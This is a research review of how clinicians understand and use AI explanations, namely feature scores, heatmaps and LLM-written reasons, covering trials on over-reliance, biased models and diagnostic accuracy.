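How much a plausible explanation should reassure a clinician depends on how often wrong predictions also come with plausible explanations. Suppose 60 of 100 alerts are correct and 40 are false, and the reasons look plausible for 90% of the correct alerts and 85% of the false ones. Then 54 correct alerts and 34 false ones have plausible reasons, so the chance that such an alert is correct is

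$$\frac{54}{54+34} \approx 61\%$$

The plausible reasons should have raised the nurse's confidence only from 60% to 61%. If only 30% of the false alerts had plausible reasons, the same calculation would give 82%, and the explanation would be well worth reading.

The percentages are invented, but a deterioration model is probably closer to the first case. It uses the same vital signs clinicians watch, so its false alerts will usually list abnormal vital signs too.

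An explanation can be more useful to a clinician who has information that the model lacks. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, showed nurses and physicians prototype explanations for a model that predicts death in a children's intensive care unit. The participants raised the case of a child with a high predicted risk because of a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. If staff have sedated and paralysed the child, a low score is expected and means little. A clinician who knows about the sedation can use the explanation to discount the prediction, but a colleague who has just come on shift may find the explanation convincing, because a low score is otherwise a plausible reason for alarm.

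### Mistakes about what the model used

The clearest direct evidence is for a much simpler misreading, in which physicians misunderstand what data the model used. Van Dort and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which seven physicians tried a prototype that rated the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The screen also showed vital signs and laboratory results, and physicians wrongly assumed that these were used to calculate the X-ray score.

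This could easily affect a decision. A physician who thinks the score already includes a low oxygen level won't factor it in herself, so it will be left out of both the score and her judgement. Or she may treat a high score and a low oxygen level as the same piece of evidence when they are separate. Clinicians want this extra information on the screen so they don't have to look it up elsewhere. The review therefore recommends keeping it but separating it clearly from the explanation.

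The Canadian physicians also couldn't tell how the cloudy areas in the lungs affected the severity score, or how that score affected the predicted need for intensive care. But they liked being able to switch the coloured overlay on and off, which let them check whether the tool consistently highlighted relevant parts of the image.

Explaining a prediction by showing similar patients can also confuse clinicians. In another of the reviewed studies, ten oncologists used a tool that explained a lung cancer prediction this way. Most found the examples confusing and thought the system was just retrieving records, with no sign of how the model had analysed the data. Their doubts may have been justified, since a list of similar patients doesn't show whether or how the model used them.

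Small display choices also cause problems. One clinician expected the factors in red to be at the top of the list, but the software had sorted the list by value. Another objected to a figure of 58.6% because the decimal implied a precision that the evidence might not support. Negative percentages and percentages that didn't add up to 100 confused people. SHAP scores can be negative and don't normally add up to 100, so displaying them as percentages can cause both problems.

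### Ratings of understanding

Most researchers measure understanding by asking clinicians about it. Brown and colleagues did this with 39 nurses and physicians from critical care and hospital medicine at two US university health systems. For each of five synthetic patients whom the model had placed at high risk, participants saw feature scores, a counterfactual and a rule (a set of conditions that is enough to keep the prediction high). They then rated their agreement with several statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

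| Average response for each patient | Feature scores | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| It helped me understand the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Changes made to a list of the five most important features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The first three rows record participants' opinions. The fourth measures their behaviour, because they ranked the features before and after seeing each explanation. The explanations influenced them a little, leading to less than one change per explanation. This doesn't establish whether they understood the explanations, since a clinician who misreads a chart may also change their ranking.

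In one of the paper's examples, the patient's oxygen setting has a feature score of 4.5, meaning it raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average across all features and times. A participant could read 4.5 as percentage points and still strongly agree that the explanation was easy to understand. A single question about what the number meant would have revealed this mistake.

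The ratings may also partly reflect attitudes to AI. Participants rated their understanding of the explanations 0.34 points higher for every extra point of trust in machine-learning models before the study. This is a reason to treat the ratings with caution, but it doesn't prove bias, because people who know more about such models might both trust them more and understand the explanations better.

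Brown and colleagues recommend that developers give priority to feature scores, but their results show only that participants slightly preferred them. When participants rated each type of explanation again at the end, feature scores got 0.85 for understanding and rules got 0.82, and the differences between types were no longer statistically significant. Brown and colleagues also warn that self-reports don't always match objective measures.

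A study of ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, shows that doctors' ratings of explanations can differ widely from their performance with them. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) recruited five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each doctor reviewed the cases of ten real COVID-19 patients. Each case came with a prediction of whether the patient needed hospital or home care and three explanations: SHAP scores, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the inputs and the outcome depend on each other.

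The doctors rated SHAP the easiest to understand and the most helpful for making a decision. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, although they knew that some would be wrong. The researchers had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the doctors agreed with all 50 correct predictions in the 100 reviews, they must have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

The study shows that doctors can find an explanation clear and helpful and still accept most of a model's mistakes. It doesn't show that SHAP misled them, because no group saw the predictions without explanations and the doctors gave their verdict only after seeing all three types. Every doctor also saw the five correct predictions first, which may have built up trust before the errors began. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic, and many of these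 cases were probably borderline.

Two of the doctors explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. They spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation and more than 30 on each tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that SHAP's ease of use may encourage over-reliance, although quick reading usually counts in its favour, and that the extra effort of reading a tree might encourage more critical thought. This is only a hypothesis, because only two people were timed.

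Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about planned software to detect early cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle and fat, in lung cancer patients. Seven considered an explanation of its predictions essential. The researchers then showed the clinicians SHAP results for an imaginary patient, with the features that contributed most to the prediction. These were scan measurements of, for example, the pancreas, certain muscles and torso fat.

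Of the 13 clinicians, seven said they were familiar with the features and five said they were partly familiar. But when questioned further, some knew only the names of the body parts and not how the measurements related to cachexia. Ten said they couldn't use the explanation to judge whether the prediction was valid. The two who said they could were both from nuclear medicine, the specialty that works with these scans.

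The answers about familiarity alone would have made the explanation look like a success. The answers about validity are self-reports too, and nobody checked whether the two nuclear medicine specialists would have caught a wrong prediction. Still, clinicians who admit that they can't use an explanation are probably right. The result is also a problem for the hospital, because the oncologists and palliative care doctors who would have to explain the prediction to patients are the ones who can't assess it.

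### When two explanations conflict

Rahman and colleagues tested whether disagreement between explanation methods makes clinicians more cautious by showing participants two explanations for the same alert. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the ward's alarm, but the second method didn't list that vital sign among its three factors. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

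The clinicians did not mind the conflict much, as long as the alert was accurate. Three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision. This makes sense if staff examine the patient after every alert, because the explanation then affects only what they look at first.

This tolerance is harder to defend outside these scenarios, when an alert might be false. Some of the clinicians also judged the methods by how well each fitted what they already thought. A senior neonatal doctor said one method made more sense because "it fits with my ground truth". A clinician who is given two explanations and picks the one she already agrees with learns very little from the second.

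Another senior doctor, however, said that information out of context could make him less certain, and three participants wanted developers to avoid ambiguous factors. The participants gave these opinions in online interviews about a desktop prototype, so they don't show what the same people would do with conflicting reasons during a busy shift.

### What nurses need

Nurses are often the first to see a deterioration alert, and they use explanations for different purposes than doctors do. In focus groups run by Barda and colleagues, 21 nurses and physicians from a children's hospital in Pittsburgh discussed five prototype displays. The physicians wanted help deciding which patients to see first and assessing how each was doing. The nurses wanted to know about important changes in a patient's condition, what they could do about them and how to justify asking a physician to come.

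Nurses tended to prefer a simple, fixed display with the factors grouped by type of assessment, while physicians liked displays they could explore. Both groups wanted less mental work. For instance, they suggested replacing "Cr change from min > 0.35" with "Cr has increased since minimum value" (Cr is creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail).

Brown and colleagues also found that physicians rated the explanations as more important after using them, while nurses' ratings didn't change. The researchers suspect that nurses' work follows set protocols more closely, so a list of reasons is less likely to change what they do. Barda's focus groups suggest that the nurses may instead have wanted explanations that went beyond the reasons for a score. Neither study tested these ideas.

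Explanations can also be misread when nurses use them to justify calling a doctor. A ward nurse might say on the phone, "The AI says it's her lactate." The model has only given lactate the largest score, but the doctor may take lactate to be the cause, or even think the model has diagnosed sepsis. The nurse and doctor may then share the same misreading. A junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that such tools can become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over a colleague's intuition. That may help a nurse whose worries a doctor would otherwise dismiss, but it could equally hurt a nurse who is worried about a patient with a low score.

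A junior paediatric nurse in the same interviews wanted the alert to name a "sepsis trigger" rather than just a temperature or heart rate. Adding that label to a model that predicts general deterioration would build the misreading into the alert. Developers would first need to train and test the model on sepsis.

There is less evidence on how well nurses understand explanations than one might expect from the number of studies that included them. Nurses or nurse anaesthetists took part in eight of the 16 studies reviewed by Van Dort and colleagues, but the review reports most of its findings for health professionals as a whole. The studies by Rahman, Barda and Brown and their colleagues all included nurses, but none tested whether nurses could interpret an explanation correctly. A simple test would be to show nurses the alert with 18 points for blood pressure and ask what would happen to the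 patient's risk if her blood pressure rose. The correct answer is that the screen doesn't show this, and a nurse who said the risk would fall by 18 points would have misread the explanation.

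## Decisions made with heatmaps and feature scores

How well clinicians understand an explanation does not determine whether they make the right decision, so some researchers have tested decisions directly. They asked clinicians to diagnose or treat patients with different amounts of help from an AI. In most of these experiments, the prediction had a large effect on decisions and the explanation had a small one. Explanations sometimes helped clinicians use good predictions better, but there is much less evidence that they helped clinicians reject bad ones.

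### What an experiment has to compare

If clinicians perform better with a prediction and an explanation than with neither, the prediction may account for all of the improvement. Measuring the effect of the explanation requires comparing clinicians who see only the prediction with clinicians who see the same prediction and its explanation.

The results also have to be split by whether the AI was right. Clinicians can follow a wrong prediction (over-reliance) or reject a correct one (under-reliance). An explanation that only makes the AI more persuasive will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, and the two effects can cancel out when the results are averaged.

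Suppose radiologists who see only the prediction get 90% of cases right when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. With a persuasive heatmap, these figures become 95% and 20%. If $w$ is the share of predictions that are wrong, the heatmap changes overall accuracy by

$$5(1-w) - 20w$$

percentage points.

| Share of wrong predictions | Accuracy with prediction alone | Accuracy with heatmap | Change |
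|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 87.5% | +2.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | 57.5% | −7.5 |

The radiologists respond to the heatmap the same way in every row, but one research team could report that it helps, another that it does nothing and a third that it does harm. A heatmap that exposed errors would instead raise the 40% without lowering the 90%.

Testing this takes a lot of wrong predictions, and a good model doesn't make many. Researchers usually add some on purpose, which may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

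### A trial with deliberately biased models

In 2023 *JAMA* published a trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan that included both comparisons. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause. A patient could have more than one cause.

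Each clinician had nine cases. According to The Hospitalist, the first two came without AI, the next six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

The predictions came from a reasonably accurate standard model for three of the six patients, and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

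Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy far more than the standard ones raised it. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen heatmaps it considered obviously wrong and had expected participants to notice.

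One possible reason is that many participants weren't looking for this kind of fault. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% didn't know a model could be systematically biased. The researchers also suggested that clinicians might need more practice with heatmaps, or that images are a poor way to describe what a model is doing.

The paper concludes that heatmaps "did not mitigate this harmful effect", which is slightly stronger than the data support. The interval includes a benefit of up to 7.2 points, almost two-thirds of the loss. If the true benefit were 2.3 points, a trial would need roughly 4,000 clinicians to detect it reliably. But even at the favourable end of the interval, accuracy with the heatmaps was 4.9 points below the baseline, which is strong evidence that these heatmaps were not an adequate safeguard.

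The trial also made faults easier to spot than they usually are, because its heatmaps highlighted the bones, and a faulty prediction usually comes with a much more plausible map. On the other hand, the participants were younger than average and answered an online survey, and radiologists might have noticed the problem sooner. The trial also compared models rather than right and wrong predictions. The standard model made mistakes too, and a model that predicts pneumonia from age will be right about some 85-year-olds.

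### Hiding the wrong predictions

If clinicians can't spot wrong predictions, a hospital could try to hide them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians and the same three conditions but no explanations. The clinicians treated three patients on their own and then six with AI. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

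The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide. Their filter therefore hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were correct. A hospital doesn't know the diagnoses in advance, so its filter would do worse.

For the conditions that the filter picked out, treatment decisions were 62% accurate without AI and 50% accurate when clinicians saw the predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message more often failed to treat conditions that needed treatment than clinicians who had no AI. This was especially common among those who had never used AI in their practice.

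The clinicians may have taken a deferral as a hint that the condition was absent. If the screen rates pneumonia as likely and defers on heart failure, a clinician could easily conclude that the heart is probably fine, much as a radiologist might take an uncoloured area of a heatmap to be normal. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making participants confirm, before continuing, that a deferral didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure, so even a nearly perfect filter could make some patients worse off.

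### Boxes and example X-rays

Another randomized experiment, in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation among 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. One group saw boxes around the parts of a chest X-ray that supported the AI's advice, while the other saw the patient's X-ray next to a typical one for the suggested diagnosis. Each physician reviewed eight cases, and the AI's advice was wrong in two of them.

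| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians' diagnoses were clearly better with boxes when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, about three in four diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation. The two kinds did not differ significantly in those cases, although two cases per physician may have been too few to detect a difference. It is uncertain whether over-reliance caused all of these errors, because the physicians didn't diagnose the same cases without advice and some may have been hard.

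The researchers also measured "simple trust", their term for how quickly a physician agrees or disagrees with the advice. Boxes made physicians agree faster, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as reliance without verification, which is consistent with the example above of the persuasive heatmap. But a box also shows the physician where to look, so some of the time saved may have come from faster checking.

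The two groups of physicians did not differ significantly in their confidence in their diagnoses or in how useful they rated the AI. Asking them which explanation worked better would therefore have missed the difference in accuracy. All the advice in the study came with an explanation, so the study can't show whether either kind was better than none. The boxes and examples were also unusually good, because radiologists had chosen them by hand.

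### Ten sonographers estimating the age of a fetus

Some AI models predict a number rather than a label. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine UK sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Each participant assessed 65 images three times, at least a day apart. They had no help the first time and saw the model's estimate, a range of about two weeks, the second time. The third time, they also saw an explanation that highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from the training data.

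The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, then to 14.3 when the explanation was added. Only the first drop was statistically significant. Without the estimate-only stage, the whole 9.2-day reduction would have been attributed to "explainable AI", although 7.8 days of it came from the estimate alone.

With explanations, six people improved by 0.2 to 7.1 days and four got worse by 0.4 to 4.6 days. A 95% confidence interval for the average change, calculated from these ten changes, runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a deterioration of 1.7 days, so it's unclear from this study whether explanations help on average.

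Over-reliance is harder to define for estimates, because almost every estimate is wrong by some amount. Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the participant's own error before she saw the model's estimate. If the model was closer to the truth, she should move towards it. If it was further away, she should not. They also measure how far she moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{second estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{model's estimate}}$$

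Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, the sonographer first estimates 26 weeks and the model estimates 31. If she changes her estimate to 28, the weight of advice is 0.4, and her reliance is appropriate because the model was closer than her first estimate. If she stays at 26, she has under-relied on the model. If the model instead estimates 36 and she moves to 31, this counts as over-reliance because the model was six weeks out and her first estimate was four weeks out, even though her new estimate is only one week out.

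The average weight of advice rose from 0.65 without explanations to 0.71 with them, and the share of images on which reliance was appropriate rose from 66% to 69%. Neither change was significant. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, whereas over-reliance was the main problem in the Michigan trial. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants who copied it every time would have beaten the group's average with explanations by almost five days.

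In that situation, an explanation can reduce errors just by being persuasive. One participant agreed with the model for 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. Neither case shows whether an explanation can help someone recognize a bad estimate.

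Participants who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve more. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, experience or opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't have used this information to decide who should see the explanations. With ten participants, though, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor.

The order of the stages is a weakness because practice may have contributed to the results of the last one. The task was also unfamiliar to the sonographers, who normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart. None of them had trained to judge age by eye.

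### What intensive care doctors looked at

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where doctors looked when an AI gave them dangerous prescribing advice. Nineteen intensive care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse.

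Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis. The doctor first chose the doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses and four explanations at once, after which the doctor could change the prescription. The explanations were:

- the five most important features
- the predicted effect on short-term mortality
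- a sentence on how much better the recommendation was than the alternatives
- the three past cases that had influenced the model most

The AI was fictitious, and the researchers wrote its advice so that two of the six recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

The doctors' eyes stopped on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Individual explanations received an average of 94 of these stops when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference too small to establish with 19 doctors. The doctors also rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but there was no clear sign that they used the explanations to do so.

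The explanations could hardly have helped doctors recognize unsafe advice, because the four shown for each patient were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Every doctor also saw the explanations, so there was no comparison group that saw only the recommendation. The study shows what doctors pay attention to, but it is weak evidence that explanations can't prevent a dangerous prescription. Nagendran and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an earlier experiment on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations.

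The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type did not match how much they had looked at it. The past cases scored only 1.4, yet doctors looked at them the most relative to their size on the screen, though they also contained a lot of text. Eye tracking can't distinguish a doctor who is learning something from one who is trying to work out what the explanation means.

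### Experiments in which explanations helped

Explanations did help radiologists in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, an experiment in which one group saw only the AI's predictions. The radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on X-rays with lesions and their accuracy on those without, was 79.1% with predictions alone and 83.8% with explanations, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

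Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%. If that rate is the accuracy on X-rays with lesions, the accuracy on clear X-rays must have risen from about 68% to 77%. Explanations would then have prevented roughly three in ten false alarms, which would spare many healthy people a follow-up scan. The averages don't show whether the radiologists used the explanations to overrule the AI's false alarms or just accepted more of its correct all-clears.

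Doctors who don't specialise in X-rays may benefit most from AI advice that marks the suggested condition on the image. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, some physicians saw these marks and others saw the same advice without them. Internal and emergency medicine physicians were significantly more accurate with the marks, according to Morton in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. Nicolson and colleagues note that radiologists did not improve significantly. Because all of the advice was correct, the experiment shows that marks can reduce under-reliance on good advice but doesn't test whether they affect over-reliance on wrong advice.

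The most encouraging evidence on faulty systems comes from an experiment in which radiologists produced 690 outlines of brain tumours (Medical Xpress, 2023). They improved when they worked with a high-performing system, but their performance could decline with a low-performing system that offered no explanation. Explanations helped to keep them from learning false information, and some radiologists even learned from the system's mistakes. A single diagnosis can't reveal this benefit, because a radiologist who learns a bad habit from an AI will repeat it with later patients.

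Some favourable studies measured trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) tested software that diagnoses skin lesions and names the features that support each diagnosis, as a dermatologist would. When clinicians and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, clinicians trusted the AI slightly more if it had also named the features they had chosen. The correlation was only 0.087, so shared reasons explained less than 1% of the variation in trust. The same clinicians showed no such correlation when they saw predictions without explanations, which suggests that the small effect came from the reasons.

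The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. Higher trust helps patients only when the AI is right, and clinicians don't always trust a more accurate tool more.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but clinicians trusted the AI with feature scores slightly less than the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat (4.62 against 4.95). When the AI explained its prediction with example patients, trust was not significantly lower than for the Centor score. Both comparisons were between a new AI tool and a familiar checklist, so the feature scores themselves may not have caused the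 lower rating.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The lung-lesion results are compatible with a benefit of 1.1 to 8.3 points, and the Michigan results under the biased models are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A true benefit of three points would fit both, even though one paper reports an improvement and the other reports none. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured accuracy differently.

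The share of wrong advice also varied. It was zero in the experiment with marks on X-rays, a quarter in the one with boxes and a third in the simulated ward. In the Michigan trial, biased models supplied half of the predictions. A persuasive explanation would look best in the experiment with marks on X-rays and worst in the Michigan trial. Hospitals can't estimate the share of wrong advice from a model's overall accuracy, because clinicians mostly see its alerts and positive findings. In the large test of chest X-ray classifiers described earlier, about half or more of the positive findings were false.

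Explanations seem more likely to help when clinicians can check them against something they can see. A radiologist can check a marked spot for a lesion, or compare a suggested outline with the edge of the tumour. The cause of respiratory failure is harder to check, because that requires the patient's history and laboratory results as well as the X-ray.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an interview study on cancer staging, found that one type of explanation helped readers verify individual lesions but not judge how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage. Readers trusted another type most because it resembled clinical reasoning, although it took more effort to read.

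Expertise probably matters, but not in a simple way. Non-radiologists gained more from the marks on X-rays, perhaps because they had more to learn about where to look. With boxes, non-radiologists benefited only when the AI reported high confidence, whereas radiologists benefited only when it reported low confidence. That pattern comes from small subgroups and needs to be replicated. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reported that the effects also depended on expertise in recent dermatology experiments. Job titles may still be a poor guide, as Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which years of experience did not predict which clinicians benefited from AI predictions.

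The studies differed most in the quality of their explanations. Some explanations were boxes drawn by radiologists, some were computed heatmaps, and some were identical for safe and dangerous advice. It is unclear whether quality affects decisions. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment with people outside medicine in which explanations made participants follow the AI more, but good explanations had no more influence than poor ones.

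Researchers can check this by scrambling the explanation and leaving the prediction alone. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did so for ten cases. The researchers shuffled the feature scores so that they belonged to the wrong features and didn't tell the clinicians, who had to choose an insulin dose. If clinicians choose the same doses with real and scrambled scores, they are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

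## Written explanations generated by language models

A heatmap or a list of scores takes effort to interpret, but anyone can read "The mole has an irregular border" and feel that they understand it. Developers can now produce such sentences easily by asking a language model to write reasons for a label that a different model chose. In two large experiments, written reasons made some people more likely to accept the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened with doctors and medical students in one experiment, but practising physicians in the other seemed to resist the effect.

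### A label from one model and reasons from another

Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a mole "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer. The software then sends the photo and the label to a language model that can process images, and instructs it to explain the diagnosis. The language model returns a few bullet points, which the software displays beside the label as the AI's reasons.

The software sends nothing about how the classifier reached its label. If $f$ is the classifier and $x$ is the photo, the language model draws its text $t$ from a probability distribution:

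$$t \sim p\bigl(t \mid x,\ f(x),\ \text{instructions}\bigr)$$

The classifier affects the language model's explanation only through its output, $f(x)$. Two classifiers might both label a photo of a mole "melanoma", one because of the mole's border and the other because of a ruler that the dermatologist laid beside it. The language model receives the same input in both cases, so its explanation can't help a doctor tell the sound classifier from the faulty one.

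The language model has the photo, so its text may still correctly describe the mole's uneven border and two shades of brown. Such an explanation is plausible, but it is faithful to how the classifier reached its prediction only by coincidence.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used this arrangement with GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-and-text model. They gave GPT-4V the classifier's label as the diagnosis and asked for the reasons. They told it to list only signs in the image that it was certain of, and to add nothing else. GPT-4V therefore had no way to report that the photo didn't fit the label, or that some signs pointed to another diagnosis.

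In one case, the classifier wrongly labeled a dysplastic nevus, an unusual-looking but benign mole, as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half", a standard warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described absent signs but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A doctor who checks such an explanation against the photo will usually find some support for it, even when the diagnosis is wrong.

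The reasons can also change between runs, because language models usually choose each word at random from the likely candidates. If the language model mentions the border as a reason in 60% of runs, there is a 48% chance that one of two runs on the same photo will mention it and the other won't ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). Developers can reduce this variation by making the software always choose the most likely word. Like fixing the random seed for SHAP, this makes the answer repeatable but no more faithful. Xu and colleagues generated each text once, so their results depend partly on chance.

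### When one model does both

A predicted finding and its written explanation can be linked more closely if the same network produces both. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, built such a network for chest X-rays. One part turns the X-ray into a 7 by 7 grid of features and uses them to predict a finding, such as pneumonia. Another part takes the same features and the predicted finding and writes a sentence about the evidence. It learned to do this from sentences in radiology reports.

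The text in this system depends on more than the label, because the classifier and the text generator use the same features. But training rewarded sentences for resembling what a radiologist had written, whether or not they described the classifier's calculation. The generator could learn to justify "pneumonia" by mentioning a cloudy area, as radiologists do, even if the classifier relied on an electrode.

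General-purpose language models can also diagnose a patient and give their own reasons, so a faithful explanation is possible but not guaranteed. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warned that a fluent and consistent reason may not have driven the model's answer.

Repeating the question tests only whether the explanation is consistent. A developer can test whether it is faithful by editing the image, as with heatmaps. If the explanation cites an uneven border but smoothing the border leaves the melanoma score unchanged, the border probably had little effect on the diagnosis. The developer can also give the language model the opposite label. If it then explains just as convincingly why the mole is harmless, its reasons for melanoma were weak evidence that the label was right.

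In the two experiments by Kayser, Xu and their colleagues, medical specialists rated whether the explanations were factually correct, and the researchers measured how people responded to them. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how written reasons affect decisions, but they did not measure how often the reasons were faithful.

### Doctors reading X-rays with text, heatmaps or both

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mostly from the UK and Romania, who had trained in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested one finding, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI gave no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a heatmap for 20, a written explanation for 20 and both for 20.

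The researchers told participants that these were four different AI models, although the same classifier made all the predictions. They set its accuracy at 70% in every condition. Three radiologists had judged which suggestions were correct and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained.

An explanation can score well even if the AI's suggestion is wrong. For example, the AI might attribute a cloudy area to bleeding in the lungs when the cause is pneumonia. An explanation that describes the cloudy area accurately would still support the wrong conclusion.

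Accuracy across all the X-rays didn't differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers analysed right and wrong suggestions separately. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with both. The risk was greatest when a wrong suggestion came with a text that the radiologists had rated as relatively correct. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

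Text had the opposite effect when the AI was right but its explanation was poor: participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, because poor text was less likely to deter them from following the AI's suggestion. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. Text therefore seems to have made the AI slightly more persuasive without helping participants tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

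The effect of heatmaps depended more on their quality. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated the heatmap as more useful if radiologists had judged it less correct. A strange-looking map apparently helped some of them notice the mistake. This is some evidence that clinicians can get information from a heatmap that the large X-ray test didn't capture, since its automatic measure checked only whether the attribution fell on the chest. But this evidence relies on participants' own ratings of what helped them.

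The combination of text and heatmap worked best when a correct suggestion came with a good explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than with the suggestion alone. This result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, although some of the others did not.

A hospital can't ensure that the quality of an explanation matches the correctness of the suggestion, because it would have to know which suggestions were wrong. When the two didn't match, accuracy with both kinds of explanation fell by 3.9 points (p = 0.06). Whether the combination helps overall depends on how often they match, and the researchers chose X-rays with a wide range of explanation quality. In ordinary use, wrong suggestions may come with poor explanations more often, which would favour the combination.

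About 39% of participants ranked text first, compared with 7% for heatmaps. They also estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two had the same accuracy. A hospital that chose between these displays by asking its doctors would probably have picked text alone, the display with the worst results when the AI was wrong. Participants also spent longer on each X-ray with text, 42.8 seconds compared with 36.0 for the suggestion alone, so quick reading doesn't explain the extra agreement.

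### Melanoma or a harmless mole

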